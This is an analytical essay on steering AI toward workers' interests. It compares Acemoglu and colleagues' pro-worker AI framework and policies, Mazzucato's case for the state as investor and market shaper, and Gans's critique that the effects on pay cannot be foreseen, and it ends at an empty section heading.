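In their February 2026 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues extend the task model into a test for AI tools. They begin with expertise, the know-how a task requires. Expertise is well paid only if the work needs it and few people have it. A school crossing guard and an air traffic controller both keep travelers from colliding, but the guard earns around $40,000 a year and the controller about $145,000, mainly because guards need at most three days of training, while controllers need years.

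They then sort technologies into five categories:

| Category | Example | Effect on labor share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a manual one | Little | Depends |
| Capital-augmenting | Faster electric cable stripper | Little | Depends |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Falls | No |
| New task-creating | Fiber optics | Rises | Yes |
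| Expertise-leveling | Oximeter, which lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a lab | Could go either way | Depends |

The first two raise output per hour, but more output can lower prices, and pay falls if prices fall faster than output rises. Expertise-leveling tools let less trained people do what only experts used to do, which helps the newcomers but may hurt the experts. Ride-hailing apps had a similar effect on taxi drivers, whose knowledge of the streets lost its value. American drivers' average earnings fell from 67 percent of the national average in 2000 to 55 percent in 2018, while many more people became drivers.

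Automation can also be harmless or welcome if it saves people time without reducing the market value of their expertise. Hollywood's screenwriters weren't paid for typing, so they happily adopted word processors, but they went on strike in 2023 partly over AI.

### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate their argument with aircraft mechanics, an occupation with 161,000 workers in the United States and median pay of $79,000. They imagine three AI tools that an airline might buy.

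They call the first the Aviation Maintenance Automator. It monitors the work through cameras and sensors on a hard hat and directs the wearer, so anyone who can use basic tools and follow instructions can service a plane. The airline still needs a worker, but not a trained one, so it would have no good reason to keep paying a mechanic's wage. Pay would fall even if the airline hired more people. The Automator is therefore an automation tool, even though no robot replaces a worker at first.

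The second, the AMT Assistant, needs a trained user (AMT is the authors' abbreviation for the occupation). The mechanic uploads photographs, notes and diagnostic data, and the tool suggests tests and repairs, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases. It lets mechanics take on rarer and harder faults. It also lets junior mechanics do work that only senior ones did before, so it is partly an expertise-leveling tool, which senior mechanics may resent.

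The third, AMT Liftoff, retrains aircraft mechanics to work on spacecraft. Of the three, the economists call only this one unequivocally pro-worker, because there are almost no spacecraft mechanics for the trainees to compete with. They admit that this is unusual, and that today's trainees may resent the next version, which would train their competitors.

All three tools are hypothetical, as are the "field trials" the paper describes for the Assistant. The example shows that three tools for one job can have three different effects on pay. It also shows how strict the standard is, since a tool can make mechanics better at their work, teach them new skills and keep planes safer, and still not be clearly pro-worker. The call-center tool that gave novices the know-how of experienced agents, like the Assistant, is not clearly pro-worker.

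### Tools that exist

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give five more examples, which they introduce as prototypes or deployed tools. One, an assistant that reads pupils' quiz answers and suggests how a teacher might regroup the class, does not exist yet. The three economists say in an endnote that they are among the people developing it.

Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, has a tool that helps electricians and engineers diagnose faulty equipment. It reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports, but there are no data on wages. The US patent office has a search tool that finds earlier inventions similar to a new one. The economists tentatively count it as pro-worker if examiners use the time they save for deeper comparisons. If examiners only do the same work faster, the tool may simply save labor.

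The best evidence comes from a food delivery platform in China. Couriers there have to call customers to get into buildings, which put those with hearing impairments at a disadvantage. In 2024 the platform added a chatbot that turns their text into speech and the customers' speech into text. The gap in customer reviews closed, and the hearing-impaired couriers, who tended to have more experience, then outperformed the others. This is a gain for people with few other options, but it does not fit the new-task category well, because couriers already had to call customers.

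The fifth example is Empowerment Companion, an assistant for cleaners, which Acemoglu and colleagues contrast with Flex, Amazon's app for its delivery drivers. Empowerment Companion tells cleaners which product will remove a grease stain and uses computer vision to check whether they have finished the job. The economists call it potentially pro-worker, but they cannot say which of the two designs works better. Employers might find Empowerment Companion more profitable if they used it the way Amazon uses Flex.

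Employers can change how they use a tool, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to subsidize pro-worker AI. For example, a camera that checks a cleaner's work can let her work without a supervisor or monitor her more strictly than her supervisor did, and the employer could switch from the first use to the second after the grant ended.

### Why the market might build too little

Pro-worker tools raise productivity, so firms ought to want them. Acemoglu and colleagues consider whether such tools are impractical or less profitable than automation, but doubt that this fully explains why they aren't used more. They give several reasons why profitable or socially valuable opportunities might go unused.

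One motive for automating is the gap in the call-center example between workers' wages and what they could earn elsewhere. Economists call this gap a rent, and Acemoglu and Restrepo have found that firms target automation at tasks with high rents. Managers in conflict with a union have another motive, since a pro-worker tool would make them more dependent on the union's members.

Another reason is path dependence in the business models of the leading AI companies, which already specialize in automation software. Start-ups also make products that suit these companies, because they build on their platforms and often hope to sell the business to one of them. Path dependence is stronger if a pro-worker tool needs years of investment while the automation product is ready to sell. Workers can add to the problem by refusing to learn new tools.

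Of these reasons, rents make the clearest case for intervention, because the firm gains at someone else's expense and no rival can compete the gain away. The argument about business models is weaker, because Acemoglu and colleagues themselves expect the market to correct some of the problem in the longer run if pro-worker tools are good business. A start-up that can sell a hospital a better tool for its nurses has a reason to do so whatever OpenAI does.

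The last reason is ideological. Many AI researchers regard artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks, as the field's highest goal. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which makes replacing workers part of the definition. *Power and Progress* traces how this goal came to dominate the field. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the goal influences what researchers attempt and what firms and agencies fund. Expecting AGI soon also discourages investment in tools for workers, since a tool for electricians looks pointless if electricians will soon have no work.

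Ideology and greed are hard to tell apart as motives for pursuing AGI. A machine that could do most jobs would be worth an enormous amount to its owner, so a company that cared only about profit might pursue it just as hard as one driven by ideology. The motive matters because changing what the field admires could redirect researchers who want glory, but only a change in what is profitable would redirect investors who want money.

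There is also little direct evidence that the market builds too few pro-worker tools. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist of how much AI investment goes to automation, and they call their view of what firms are adopting an "informal assessment." They write in the Brookings abstract that market failures lead to "systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, but in the National Bureau of Economic Research abstract they write only that these failures "may lead to underinvestment."

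### The nine policies

The paper proposes nine directions for policy, each of which uses a different lever:

| Direction | Lever | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Public purchasing | Governments ask for tools that support nurses and teachers |
| AI expertise in government | Public staff | Agencies can set goals for AI and judge what they buy |
| Grants | Research subsidies | More research on AI that works well with people |
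| Competition for excellence | Prizes | Governments reward tools that work instead of specifying them in advance |
| Tax reform | Relative cost of labor and machines | Hiring and training bear the same tax as equipment and software |
| Antitrust | Market structure | Firms with other business models have room to grow |
| Worker voice | Bargaining power and workplace rules | Workers influence how employers use AI, including for surveillance |
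| Expertise theft | Property rights | Workers and creators control the use of their work to train AI |
| Licensing | Rules on who may do a job | Nurse practitioners, for example, do more of what doctors do |

Government purchasing can influence which AI tools get built by increasing the size of their market. American government insurance programs paid $2.1 trillion for health care in 2023, 43 percent of the total, and they could pay for care that nurse practitioners deliver with the help of AI. Developers who expect that revenue have a reason to build the tools. The government would not have to forbid anything, but it would need officials who can tell whether a tool supports nurses or is only marketed that way, which is the reason for the second proposal.

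Grants and prizes lower the cost of one kind of research or raise its reward. Acemoglu and colleagues want the money to go especially to designing AI that improves its users' decisions, because some combinations of people and AI do worse than either alone. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which they think is enough to make a difference. They are less sure about competitions in the style of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, because China lets many of the firms it subsidizes fail and American politicians might not tolerate that.

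The tax proposal depends on the claim that the American tax code favors machines, which is based on measured tax rates for labor, equipment and software. The case for antitrust depends on whether a few companies will dominate AI. Cowen argued in the interview that cheap open-source models make the market extraordinarily competitive. Acemoglu said there was about a 30 percent chance, a figure he said he was making up, that the profits will go to chip makers or application developers instead of the companies that build the models.

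Worker voice and property rights influence how employers use AI as much as they influence what developers invent. They are also the only proposals that would do much about a tool like Amazon Flex. But property rights could also hurt pro-worker tools. Schneider Electric trained its assistant, one of the paper's chief examples, on reports written by its engineers. A law that let those engineers withhold their work would have made the assistant harder to build.

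Looser licensing also fits poorly with the rest of the list. It would let people with less training compete with established professionals, a kind of change that the paper's own scheme does not count as clearly pro-worker. The proposal makes sense as a way to make health care cheaper and give nurses better jobs, but doctors, who are also workers, would lose some of their pay.

Acemoglu and colleagues do not rank their nine policy suggestions or estimate how far any of them would shift investment. Several would have merit even if AI had no bias toward automation. *Building pro-worker AI*, their short summary for Brookings, is firmer in tone and says governments "should" do many of the things the paper suggests, but it adds no evidence.

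### What Acemoglu has said since

Part of the case depends on AI's limits, and AI has improved faster than Acemoglu expected. In the February paper, he and his coauthors argue that AI will usually be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement because it is not reliable enough to work alone. One of their examples is an AI vending machine that gave away a PlayStation. In July he told Conversations with Tyler that he would raise his 2024 forecast of small productivity gains, but "not radically", because applications had spread more slowly than the models had advanced. He said that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, made the future much more uncertain. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* that by August he was praising AI's mathematical proofs and saying that only someone with their head in the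 sand could call it a stochastic parrot, a program that produces plausible text without understanding.

He still expects work to change slowly. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site that published a translation of his July essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, reports his forecast that AI will fully replace less than 5 percent of work in ten years. He cites the precedent of speech recognition software. Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997, but consumers got little from the technology for two decades because of takeovers, poor marketing and compatibility problems.

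In the task model, a more capable machine saves more money, so automation becomes less "so-so" and its effect on average pay is closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top. But better AI also weakens the proposed remedy of creating new tasks. New tasks help workers only if people do them better than machines, relative to cost, and the model assumes that they do. If an AI model can learn a new kind of work as quickly as a person can, inventing new work will not restore the labor share. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cannot rule that out. They say AGI is distant and that it would be foolish to plan only for a future in which it arrives.

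The list of policies has changed somewhat. The July essay calls for equal taxes on labor and capital, public subsidies for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising, and a market for high-quality data so that experts can sell what they know. The advertising tax is new and is meant to reduce the dominance of the largest technology companies. Lichtenberg reports that Acemoglu's book *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, published in August, also calls for a stronger safety net and more redistribution. Both would help workers even if efforts to redirect AI failed.

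Acemoglu has also described a smaller role for government. When Cowen asked whether a regulator would have to inspect how each company uses AI, Acemoglu said he had never wanted an official to decide which AI is pro-worker and allow only that. He said change has to start with technology companies' aspirations and the story they tell about AI, and that public policy has "a supporting role." At the paper's launch, he had similarly said that putting the whole burden on government would not work, and Autor had said he hoped to steer AI "modestly," according to the Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026).

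That answer protects him from the charge that he wants central planning, and from some of the objections of Gans and other critics, who doubt that officials could steer the technology. But it doesn't explain how to carry out the first and most important step, changing the ideology of a scientific field. In the February paper, five months earlier, he and his coauthors wrote that as economists they had little to say about how to do this.

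The bias he wants to correct may be modest too. IWB Blog's *Could AI Help Remake Liberal Democracy* (2026) quotes a 2025 speech in which he said economic incentives create "a small or moderate bias towards too much automation", and he adds the influence of AGI to that. This fits his estimate for industrial robots, where the wrong mix of research cost society about 1 percent of consumption. It fits less well with his warning, in Lichtenberg's interview, that liberal democracy could not survive if half or more of the population became jobless. A small bias would hardly decide between that future and a good one unless path dependence magnified it.

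Acemoglu's most recent argument does not depend on a market failure. In October he posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, which Gans (2026) collected with replies in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. Acemoglu wrote that if AI will transform jobs, politics and daily life as its makers say, democratic institutions should decide its direction, and leaving the decision to experts would be dangerous. A voter could accept this even if the market were perfectly efficient, just as a town may refuse a profitable quarry. But his argument requires government to play much more than a supporting role. Democratic institutions act mainly through laws, taxes and budgets, and if these can only slightly influence AI's direction, voters will not be able to put their decision into effect.

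## Mazzucato's case for the state as investor in and shaper of AI

Mariana Mazzucato gives government the leading role that Acemoglu hesitates to give it. She argues that states have directed technology for decades, and that they should direct AI deliberately and get more for the public in return.

### Who took the risk

Mazzucato's best-known book, *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), argues that public agencies often invest first, when a technology is too uncertain for private investors, and that companies follow once somebody has shown that it works. This disputes the usual picture of innovation, in which bold companies take the risks and government does not interfere. The Pentagon's DARPA funded the network that became the internet, and the Defense Department built the satellite navigation system GPS. In a profile by the IMF (2020), Mazzucato remarks that Uber, the standard example of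 private disruption, depends totally on GPS.

Mazzucato (2026), in *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it*, tells a similar story about AI. In the 1970s DARPA paid Carnegie Mellon, MIT and the Stanford Research Institute to work on speech recognition, and they built systems that could recognize 1,000 words. DARPA kept funding research on language and learning through the 1980s and 1990s, long before anyone could sell a voice assistant. She also credits public money with some of the early work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models.

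Mazzucato complains that the public pays for failed investments and gets little from successful ones. In 2009 the US Department of Energy backed loans of $465 million to Tesla and $500 million to Solyndra, a maker of solar panels. Solyndra went bankrupt two years later, at taxpayers' expense. Tesla thrived, but by her account the government would have received three million Tesla shares only if the company had failed. She would have had the government receive them if it succeeded. To cover the Solyndra loan, those shares would have had to gain about $167 each, which Tesla's briefly did in 2013, although the share prices she quotes for that year are too high. Tesla did repay its loan early and with interest, which is all that an ordinary lender expects.

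One reply is that the state already gets its return through taxes on successful companies. In a 2024 essay for Project Syndicate, Mazzucato and Fausto Gernone answer that critics accuse firms including Apple and Google, which both benefited greatly from public support, of using foreign operations to avoid tax. Either way, a share of the profits need not bring influence over the technology, since a government could own a tenth of an AI company and have no say in what it builds.

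### Goals and terms

Mazzucato calls setting a market's goals and terms "market shaping." She and Gernone use the internet as an example. Its "end-to-end" design delivers data regardless of content, so anyone can start a new service without asking the network's owner. DARPA helped coordinate that choice before a commercial internet existed, and the choice affected which businesses could exist later. They contrast this with the telephone, where AT&T persuaded the Federal Communications Commission in 1955 to ban a device that reduced noise on receivers. The contrast reflects less well on government than they suggest, because the commission was a public agency and sided with the monopolist.

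A mission is a public goal that is specific enough to measure but leaves the method open. The European Union, for example, aims to cut plastic litter at sea by at least half by 2030. In *Directing growth*, Mazzucato (2025) argues that companies in many industries can see from such a target where public money and demand will go, and will invest in their own solutions. Government then supports whoever is willing to work on the problem, so it doesn't have to guess which firm or technology will succeed.

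A mission can also leave its effect on workers open. If a government aimed to halve the wait for a cancer diagnosis, companies might offer software that helps radiologists read more scans, or software that reads the scans without them. If the government prefers one of these, it has to specify that in the contract.

That is the purpose of conditionality, the obligations a firm accepts in return for public support. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $53 billion for semiconductor manufacturing, research and training. Recipients could not spend the money on dividends or share buybacks. Those with projects above $150 million also had to plan childcare for their workers and share profits above a threshold with the government. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government gets a quarter of a factory's profits above $1.2 billion. It would get $200 million if the factory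 made $2 billion and nothing if the factory made $1 billion. Because the company pays only when profits exceed the threshold, this discourages investment less than a fixed fee would.

Mazzucato thinks the CHIPS terms should have gone further, with workers on company boards and agreements to protect the right to organize. Supporters of the "abundance" agenda, who want to remove obstacles to building things, reply that such terms slow investment. She concedes that too many conditions can stifle enterprise, but gives no rule for deciding where the limit is.

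Even well-drafted conditions work only if the company accepts the subsidy, and it will turn down $100 million if the conditions would cost it $120 million. The leading AI developers raise so much money privately that a grant is unlikely to change their plans much. Governments have more leverage where they control something the developers cannot easily get elsewhere, such as medical records, permission to build or a large public contract.

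### Algorithmic attention rents

Mazzucato's main worry about AI is how companies will make money from it. She and two collaborators, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss, have studied how online platforms profit from deciding what people see. They call these profits algorithmic attention rents. A rent here is income beyond what a company needs to keep providing its service, which it gets by controlling something scarce, in this case the top of the page.

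Suppose 1,000 people search a shopping site for a kettle. Fifty buy whichever kettle is listed first, and ten buy the second. The maker of a good kettle earns $8 a sale, so moving from second place to first brings it 40 more sales, worth $320. The maker of a worse kettle has the same costs but charges $2 more, so it earns $10 a sale and the same move is worth $400. Ranking by quality would put the good kettle first. If the site auctions the top place instead, the maker of the worse kettle wins, the site collects at least $320, and most buyers pay more for an inferior product.

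A new site could not do this, because shoppers would leave. It has to rank products honestly until shoppers are used to trusting the order and sellers cannot do without those shoppers. After that it can sell the places in the ranking that it used to give away, and quality can fall quite far before many people notice.

In *Behind the Clicks*, Rock, Strauss and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in Amazon's search results and the products shoppers clicked on most. More prominent products got more clicks even when they cost more or had worse ratings. Four of the top five results were typically advertisements, and within those five neither a higher price nor lower relevance made a significant difference. These correlations fit the theory, but Amazon may be giving prominent places to products that people like for reasons the researchers did not measure.

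O'Reilly, Strauss and colleagues extend the argument to AI in *To Better Forecast AI, We Need to Learn Where Its Money Is Pointing* (2024). Most risks of a new technology are hard to foresee, but they think one can often predict where a company's way of making money will conflict with its users' interests. Anyone who studies only what AI models can do will miss such conflicts. Mazzucato and Gernone warned in the same month that AI services could follow Google and Amazon into selling attention while the quality of information declined.

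Half of that forecast has come true. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort" in October 2024, according to CTech. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by the end of August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) attributes the change to the huge cost of running the models. The revenue is still small, about a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users.

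There is no comparable evidence that the answers have become worse. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that advertisements will be labeled and separate from the answers, and will not influence them. OpenAI will be more tempted to break that promise as its advertising revenue grows. PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users* quotes Altman as saying that advertisements on a Google search depend on "Google doing badly", since a perfect result would leave little reason to click on anything else. Likewise, a user whose chatbot names the best kettle has little reason to click on an advertisement for another. A chatbot also tends to give one answer instead of a list, so its users would find a slanted recommendation harder to spot.

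Competition may prevent this for a while. People can switch chatbots more easily than a merchant can leave Amazon, and when OpenAI announced its plans for advertisements, Google said it had no plans to put them in its Gemini app. The theory predicts that quality will fall once users are locked in, so it is hard to refute while they can still leave.

### Public computers, public contracts, public staff

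Mazzucato and Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission, applied these ideas to Britain in *Governing AI for the public interest* (The Jordan Times, 2025). They want the country to build public AI infrastructure because Amazon, Google and Microsoft control 67 percent of the cloud computing market. Their model is EuroStack, a European initiative for cloud computing, chips, AI and data that Mazzucato describes as a set of public goods.

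Public infrastructure can influence AI's direction because the owner of a computing center decides who may use it and on what terms. A public center could give computing time to a hospital developing a tool that no company expects to profit from, or require users to publish their models. The extra capacity would probably speed AI up as well. But a public center has this influence only over people who need it, which excludes companies with their own data centers. Mazzucato and Valletti propose connecting and adding to existing infrastructure, rather than replacing all private data centers, and supporting smaller firms. They would fund this partly through a windfall tax on AI platforms, on the grounds that the platforms extract their data from the internet, a common resource.

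Others in the movement for "public AI" go further. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* borrows Mazzucato's idea of the common good and gives states a leading role in building public AI systems. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning both companies into government agencies if investors lose faith in them.

Mazzucato would also attach conditions to subsidies and purchases. In her 2026 book excerpt, she suggests missions for AI in health care, climate policy and democratic participation, with a public stake in the results through shares, licenses or ownership of data. One precedent is the British government's support for the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, which came with provisions to keep the price affordable, limit profits during the pandemic and promote knowledge sharing.

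The terms on which governments supported factories may not suit data centers. A planned center in Rostock, Germany, would initially have the capacity to use as much electricity as about 600,000 households but create only around 120 permanent jobs, according to Social Europe's *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure*. A government supporting such a project could get more by asking for computing time or waste heat, which might warm homes in the city, than by asking for jobs.

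This approach works only if officials understand what they are buying. In *Directing growth*, Mazzucato objects to the habit of hiring consulting firms for work that civil servants used to do, because people learn such work by doing it. For example, a ministry that pays consultants to negotiate its first AI contract will not learn how to negotiate the next one.

### Programs that meet her conditions

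The CHIPS program came close to Mazzucato's model on paper, though it supports the chips that AI runs on, not AI itself. It set public goals, limited how companies could use the money and gave the government a share of unusually high profits. In August 2025, Intel announced that the US government would take a stake of about 10 percent in the company and that the profit-sharing terms on its earlier grants would end. The government got shares in Intel, as Mazzucato had wanted it to get in Tesla, but it is a passive investor without a seat on the board, so the deal did little to direct what Intel makes.

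She and Valletti regard the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan as mostly a subsidy. They say it spends billions without clear objectives and risks sending much of the money to foreign technology giants. That is a little harsh, since the plan also aims to increase publicly controlled computing power twentyfold by 2030, which is close to their own proposal. They are harsher about the National Health Service's contract with the American data company Palantir, which they call a "perfect example of what to avoid."

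Apertus, the Swiss public language model, meets Mazzucato's demand for public ownership and has a public purpose, but it has not visibly changed the market. The European Union's AI Factories offer researchers and start-ups time on publicly controlled supercomputers. Their influence on the direction of AI depends on how they choose among applicants.

American tax breaks for data centers are closer to pure subsidy. AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* calls on Congress to repeal some of this support and attach enforceable conditions to the rest. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* compares today's data centers with the railroads, whose history is a warning. The government subsidized the railroads without setting rules for their behavior, and after decades of complaints about unfair treatment of shippers and towns,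 Congress had to create a federal regulator in 1887.

### Mazzucato and Acemoglu

Acemoglu wants government to correct the market's wrong signals, ideally where it can measure the error. Mazzucato thinks this goal is too modest. In an interview with the German magazine Surplus, she says that economists treat public action as a repair for market failure, when they should treat the common good as an aim in itself (Mazzucato 2026). Her approach doesn't require proof that AI is biased toward automation, since a country may want better cancer care whether or not the market has failed. But it doesn't show how much to spend. Acemoglu's formula at least produces a number that can be debated, while Mazzucato's approach has no common scale for comparing two missions that compete for the same engineers.

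Acemoglu's and Mazzucato's policy tools overlap more than their theories do. Acemoglu's list includes grants and public purchasing, and Mazzucato supports a windfall tax. But Acemoglu emphasizes a tax system that stops favoring machines, which would affect every firm a little without anyone judging its plans. Mazzucato emphasizes the state acting as an investor, making a few large commitments and negotiating the terms. Her approach could change a particular technology much more, but it leaves more room for an expensive mistake.

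They also differ over who should benefit. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson ask whether a tool raises the value of workers' expertise, while Mazzucato asks whether it creates public value, which includes benefits to patients, taxpayers and citizens. Software that replaces radiologists and finds more cancers at lower cost could meet her test but not theirs. She cares about workers' bargaining power, as her criticism of CHIPS shows, but treats it as one of the terms of a good contract. Under her approach, anyone who wants AI to preserve skilled work would have to make that a separate mission.

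### Did the state mean to do it?

The longest-running objection to the entrepreneurial state is that Mazzucato chooses her successes after the fact. Mingardi (2015), in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State*, points out that government spending in Western democracies grew from about 10 percent of national output to more than 40 percent during the twentieth century. With so much money going out, it would be surprising if none of it had gone near an important invention. He adds that Britain industrialized with hardly any public investment in research, and that private companies pioneered the railways, which Mazzucato had listed among the state's achievements. (He is on firmer ground in Britain than in America, where the railroads had public subsidies.)

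The Pentagon paid for computer networks for military reasons, and Mingardi's better argument is that probably no one there envisioned the commercial internet. If he is right, it was a lucky side effect of defense spending. That would still be a good reason to fund research, but it would not show that governments can pick a direction and get the result they want, which is what steering AI requires.

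In the IMF profile, the economist Arthur Diamond argues that officials are too far from the details to follow a hunch. Mazzucato replies by asking how a state so unsuited to pursuing hunches came to spend billions on GPS long before taxi apps existed. This is a fair answer to Diamond, but it somewhat helps Mingardi's case, because nobody built GPS for taxis. Speech recognition is a better example for her, because DARPA set the 1,000-word target at the start and researchers met it. But that goal was technical, and the present dispute is mostly about social goals.

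A list of successes also doesn't show what the money would have achieved elsewhere. Deirdre McCloskey and Mingardi argue in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2020), that public research money displaces some private research and tends to reach favored voters. Mazzucato believes that well-designed public investment attracts private money. The history of DARPA cannot settle the disagreement, because nobody knows what its researchers would otherwise have done.

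The problem of favored firms may be worse for AI than for most technologies, because a few companies have most of the expertise and a great deal to gain. Mazzucato and Valletti themselves cite the appointment of the head of Microsoft UK as chair of the British government's advisory council on industrial strategy. Contracts negotiated one firm at a time give such companies more opportunities to seek favors than a uniform tax does. Mazzucato responds that public choice theory, the branch of economics that treats officials as self-interested, overlooks the state's ability to shape markets for public benefit. Her response explains what a good government could do, but not why officials who face heavy lobbying would do it.

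Wennberg and Sandström (2022), in *Questioning the Entrepreneurial State*, draw the opposite policy conclusion. They collect evidence that large programs with specific, noble aims, including "green deals," have often failed. They recommend broad policies that improve conditions for all firms and deal with the vested interests that block new firms. A broad policy is harder for one company to exploit, but the firms that build and buy AI tools would still decide whether to help workers or replace them.

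Mazzucato largely agrees with her critics that many states lack the necessary skill. She wants them to acquire it by hiring good people and letting them experiment, while the critics want them to attempt less. DARPA is an uncertain guide because it is small and unusually independent, and its managers stay only a few years, which a health ministry cannot easily copy. The headline of her Surplus interview quotes Mazzucato as saying that governments are implementing her ideas wrongly. She may well be right, but if successes count as evidence for the entrepreneurial state and failures are blamed on bad implementation, no program could count against the idea. A fairer test would be to set each program's goals and spending limit before it starts, and to count all the programs afterwards, including failures such as Solyndra.

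## The case that governments cannot choose AI's direction

Mazzucato's critics mostly doubt that governments have the skill to direct technology. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, makes the more basic objection that nobody can tell in advance how a tool will affect people's pay. He thinks even a very able official who wanted AI to help workers would therefore not know which tools to support.

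### Why helpful tools are hard to recognize

In his 2026 critique of the pro-worker paper, Gans objects first to its definition. A pro-worker tool has to expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. A tool that gives many more people the same ability makes that ability less scarce, so it can meet the first requirement while lowering the value of workers' expertise.

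His best example is schooling. When few people could read and write, those who could benefited greatly from the skill, and universal education ended their advantage. Under the paper's definition, schools would be an expertise-leveling technology with mixed effects, yet hardly anyone thinks that universal education was bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that a technology can fail their test and still be good for society. That answers the objection but makes the definition less useful, because an official can't decide whether to oppose a tool just from knowing that it fails the test.

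It is also hard to forecast how an AI tool will affect workers. According to the paper, schools that use its assistant for teachers "might ultimately want to hire more teachers." Gans takes "might" as a sign of uncertainty, and thinks nobody could be sure. The same assistant could let people with less training teach well, which would help schools that can't find teachers but might lower the pay of the teachers they already have.

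Gans had made the underlying argument with Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb in *The Turing Transformation* (2023). When a machine takes over one task, the rest of the job can open up to people who were good at everything except that task. Whether inequality rises or falls depends on whose task it was, so they advise policymakers to look at outcomes and worry less about whether engineers set out to automate something. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) gives an everyday example. The blogger used to walk to the library stacks to find an article. Now he looks articles up from his desk, so he checks many more.

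AEI, a free-market think tank, also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that planners in Washington lack the detailed, current knowledge that businesses have. It cites cash machines, which made bank branches so cheap to run that banks opened more of them and moved the tellers into customer service, and spreadsheets, which created careers in financial analysis. These examples were picked after they had turned out well, which is the same fault critics find in Mazzucato's. The commentary ends by confidently predicting that AI will raise productivity and that higher wages will follow, although the rest of the piece calls these outcomes unpredictable.

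Some evidence suggests that experts find these forecasts hard. The economics blogger Noah Smith points to a 2026 paper in which Acemoglu, Autor and two coauthors find that American regions with lower birth rates had faster wage growth. They think the scarcity of young workers led firms to adopt labor-saving technology, which raised pay. Smith thinks this contradicts Acemoglu's earlier work with Restrepo, which found that industrial robots lowered pay. The task model allows both results, because a machine that fills a vacancy displaces nobody, and one that displaces workers still raises average pay if it saves enough money. But to predict whether a machine will raise or lower wages, an official would have to know how scarce workers will be and how much the machine will save.

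### Navigation software and taxi drivers

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on what one counts. Suppose a city has 10,000 taxi drivers who have spent years learning the streets and earn $30 an hour. Then navigation software makes their knowledge unnecessary. People who earn $18 an hour in shops start driving, fares fall, and residents take more trips. In the end there are 25,000 drivers who earn $20 an hour. (To keep the arithmetic simple, drivers keep the whole fare.)

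| | Change per hour |
|---|---|
| Pay of the original drivers | −$100,000 |
| Newcomers' gain over their old jobs | +$30,000 |
| Total pay of all drivers | +$200,000 |
| Gain to passengers | +$175,000 |

Passengers save $100,000 on trips they would have taken anyway and get about $75,000 of benefit from the extra trips. The software is bad for workers if only the original drivers count, and still bad if new drivers count too, because they gain less than the original drivers lose. It looks good if the measure is total pay or the number of jobs, or if passengers are included, since most of them are also workers.

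The forecast depends mainly on how many more trips people take when fares fall by a third. If cheaper rides had created work for only 2,000 new drivers, total pay would have fallen from $300,000 to $240,000 an hour. An official could estimate that response from past changes in fares, but foreseeing the ride-hailing business itself would have been much harder. In 2000, satellite navigation looked like a gadget to help taxi drivers find an address. It allowed almost anyone with a car to compete with taxi drivers only after smartphones arrived and companies used them to match drivers with passengers.

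Ride-hailing also depended on city governments letting drivers carry passengers without a taxi license. So part of what seems like a technology's unpredictable effect resulted from governments' decisions, or their failure to make them. New York City capped the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018, after seeing their effect on drivers and traffic. Governments can wait for this kind of evidence before they regulate how people use a technology, but they have to guess when they fund research.

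Gans shows convincingly that officials can't be sure which AI tools will help workers, but funding a tool can still be worthwhile if they are right often enough. Suppose a $2 million grant for a tool produces $10 million of benefit to society if the tool helps workers and $10 million of harm if it doesn't. The grant pays off on average if officials choose correctly more than 60 percent of the time. Officials don't need to classify tools at all to tax labor and machines equally or to give workers a say in how their employer uses AI.

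Gans also complains that the paper's nine policies have no obvious connection to any market failure. This is a little harsh, because the paper does identify a market failure in employers' incentive to automate jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere. But only a few of the policies target that incentive, and licensing reform and government expertise hardly address it.

Gans proposes deploying AI and learning from the results instead. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarizes a study in which he argues that some harms, including the replacement of workers, are hard to assess without real use, so slowing AI down also delays the discovery of its problems. The argument is weaker if a mistake can't be undone. Acemoglu's estimates support Gans on this point, because they imply that path dependence in automation is too weak to make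 a temporary push permanent, so a mistake in the direction of research could be corrected later. But a later correction will not restore the career of a 55-year-old driver whose knowledge of the streets has lost its value.

### When the assistant no longer needs the expert

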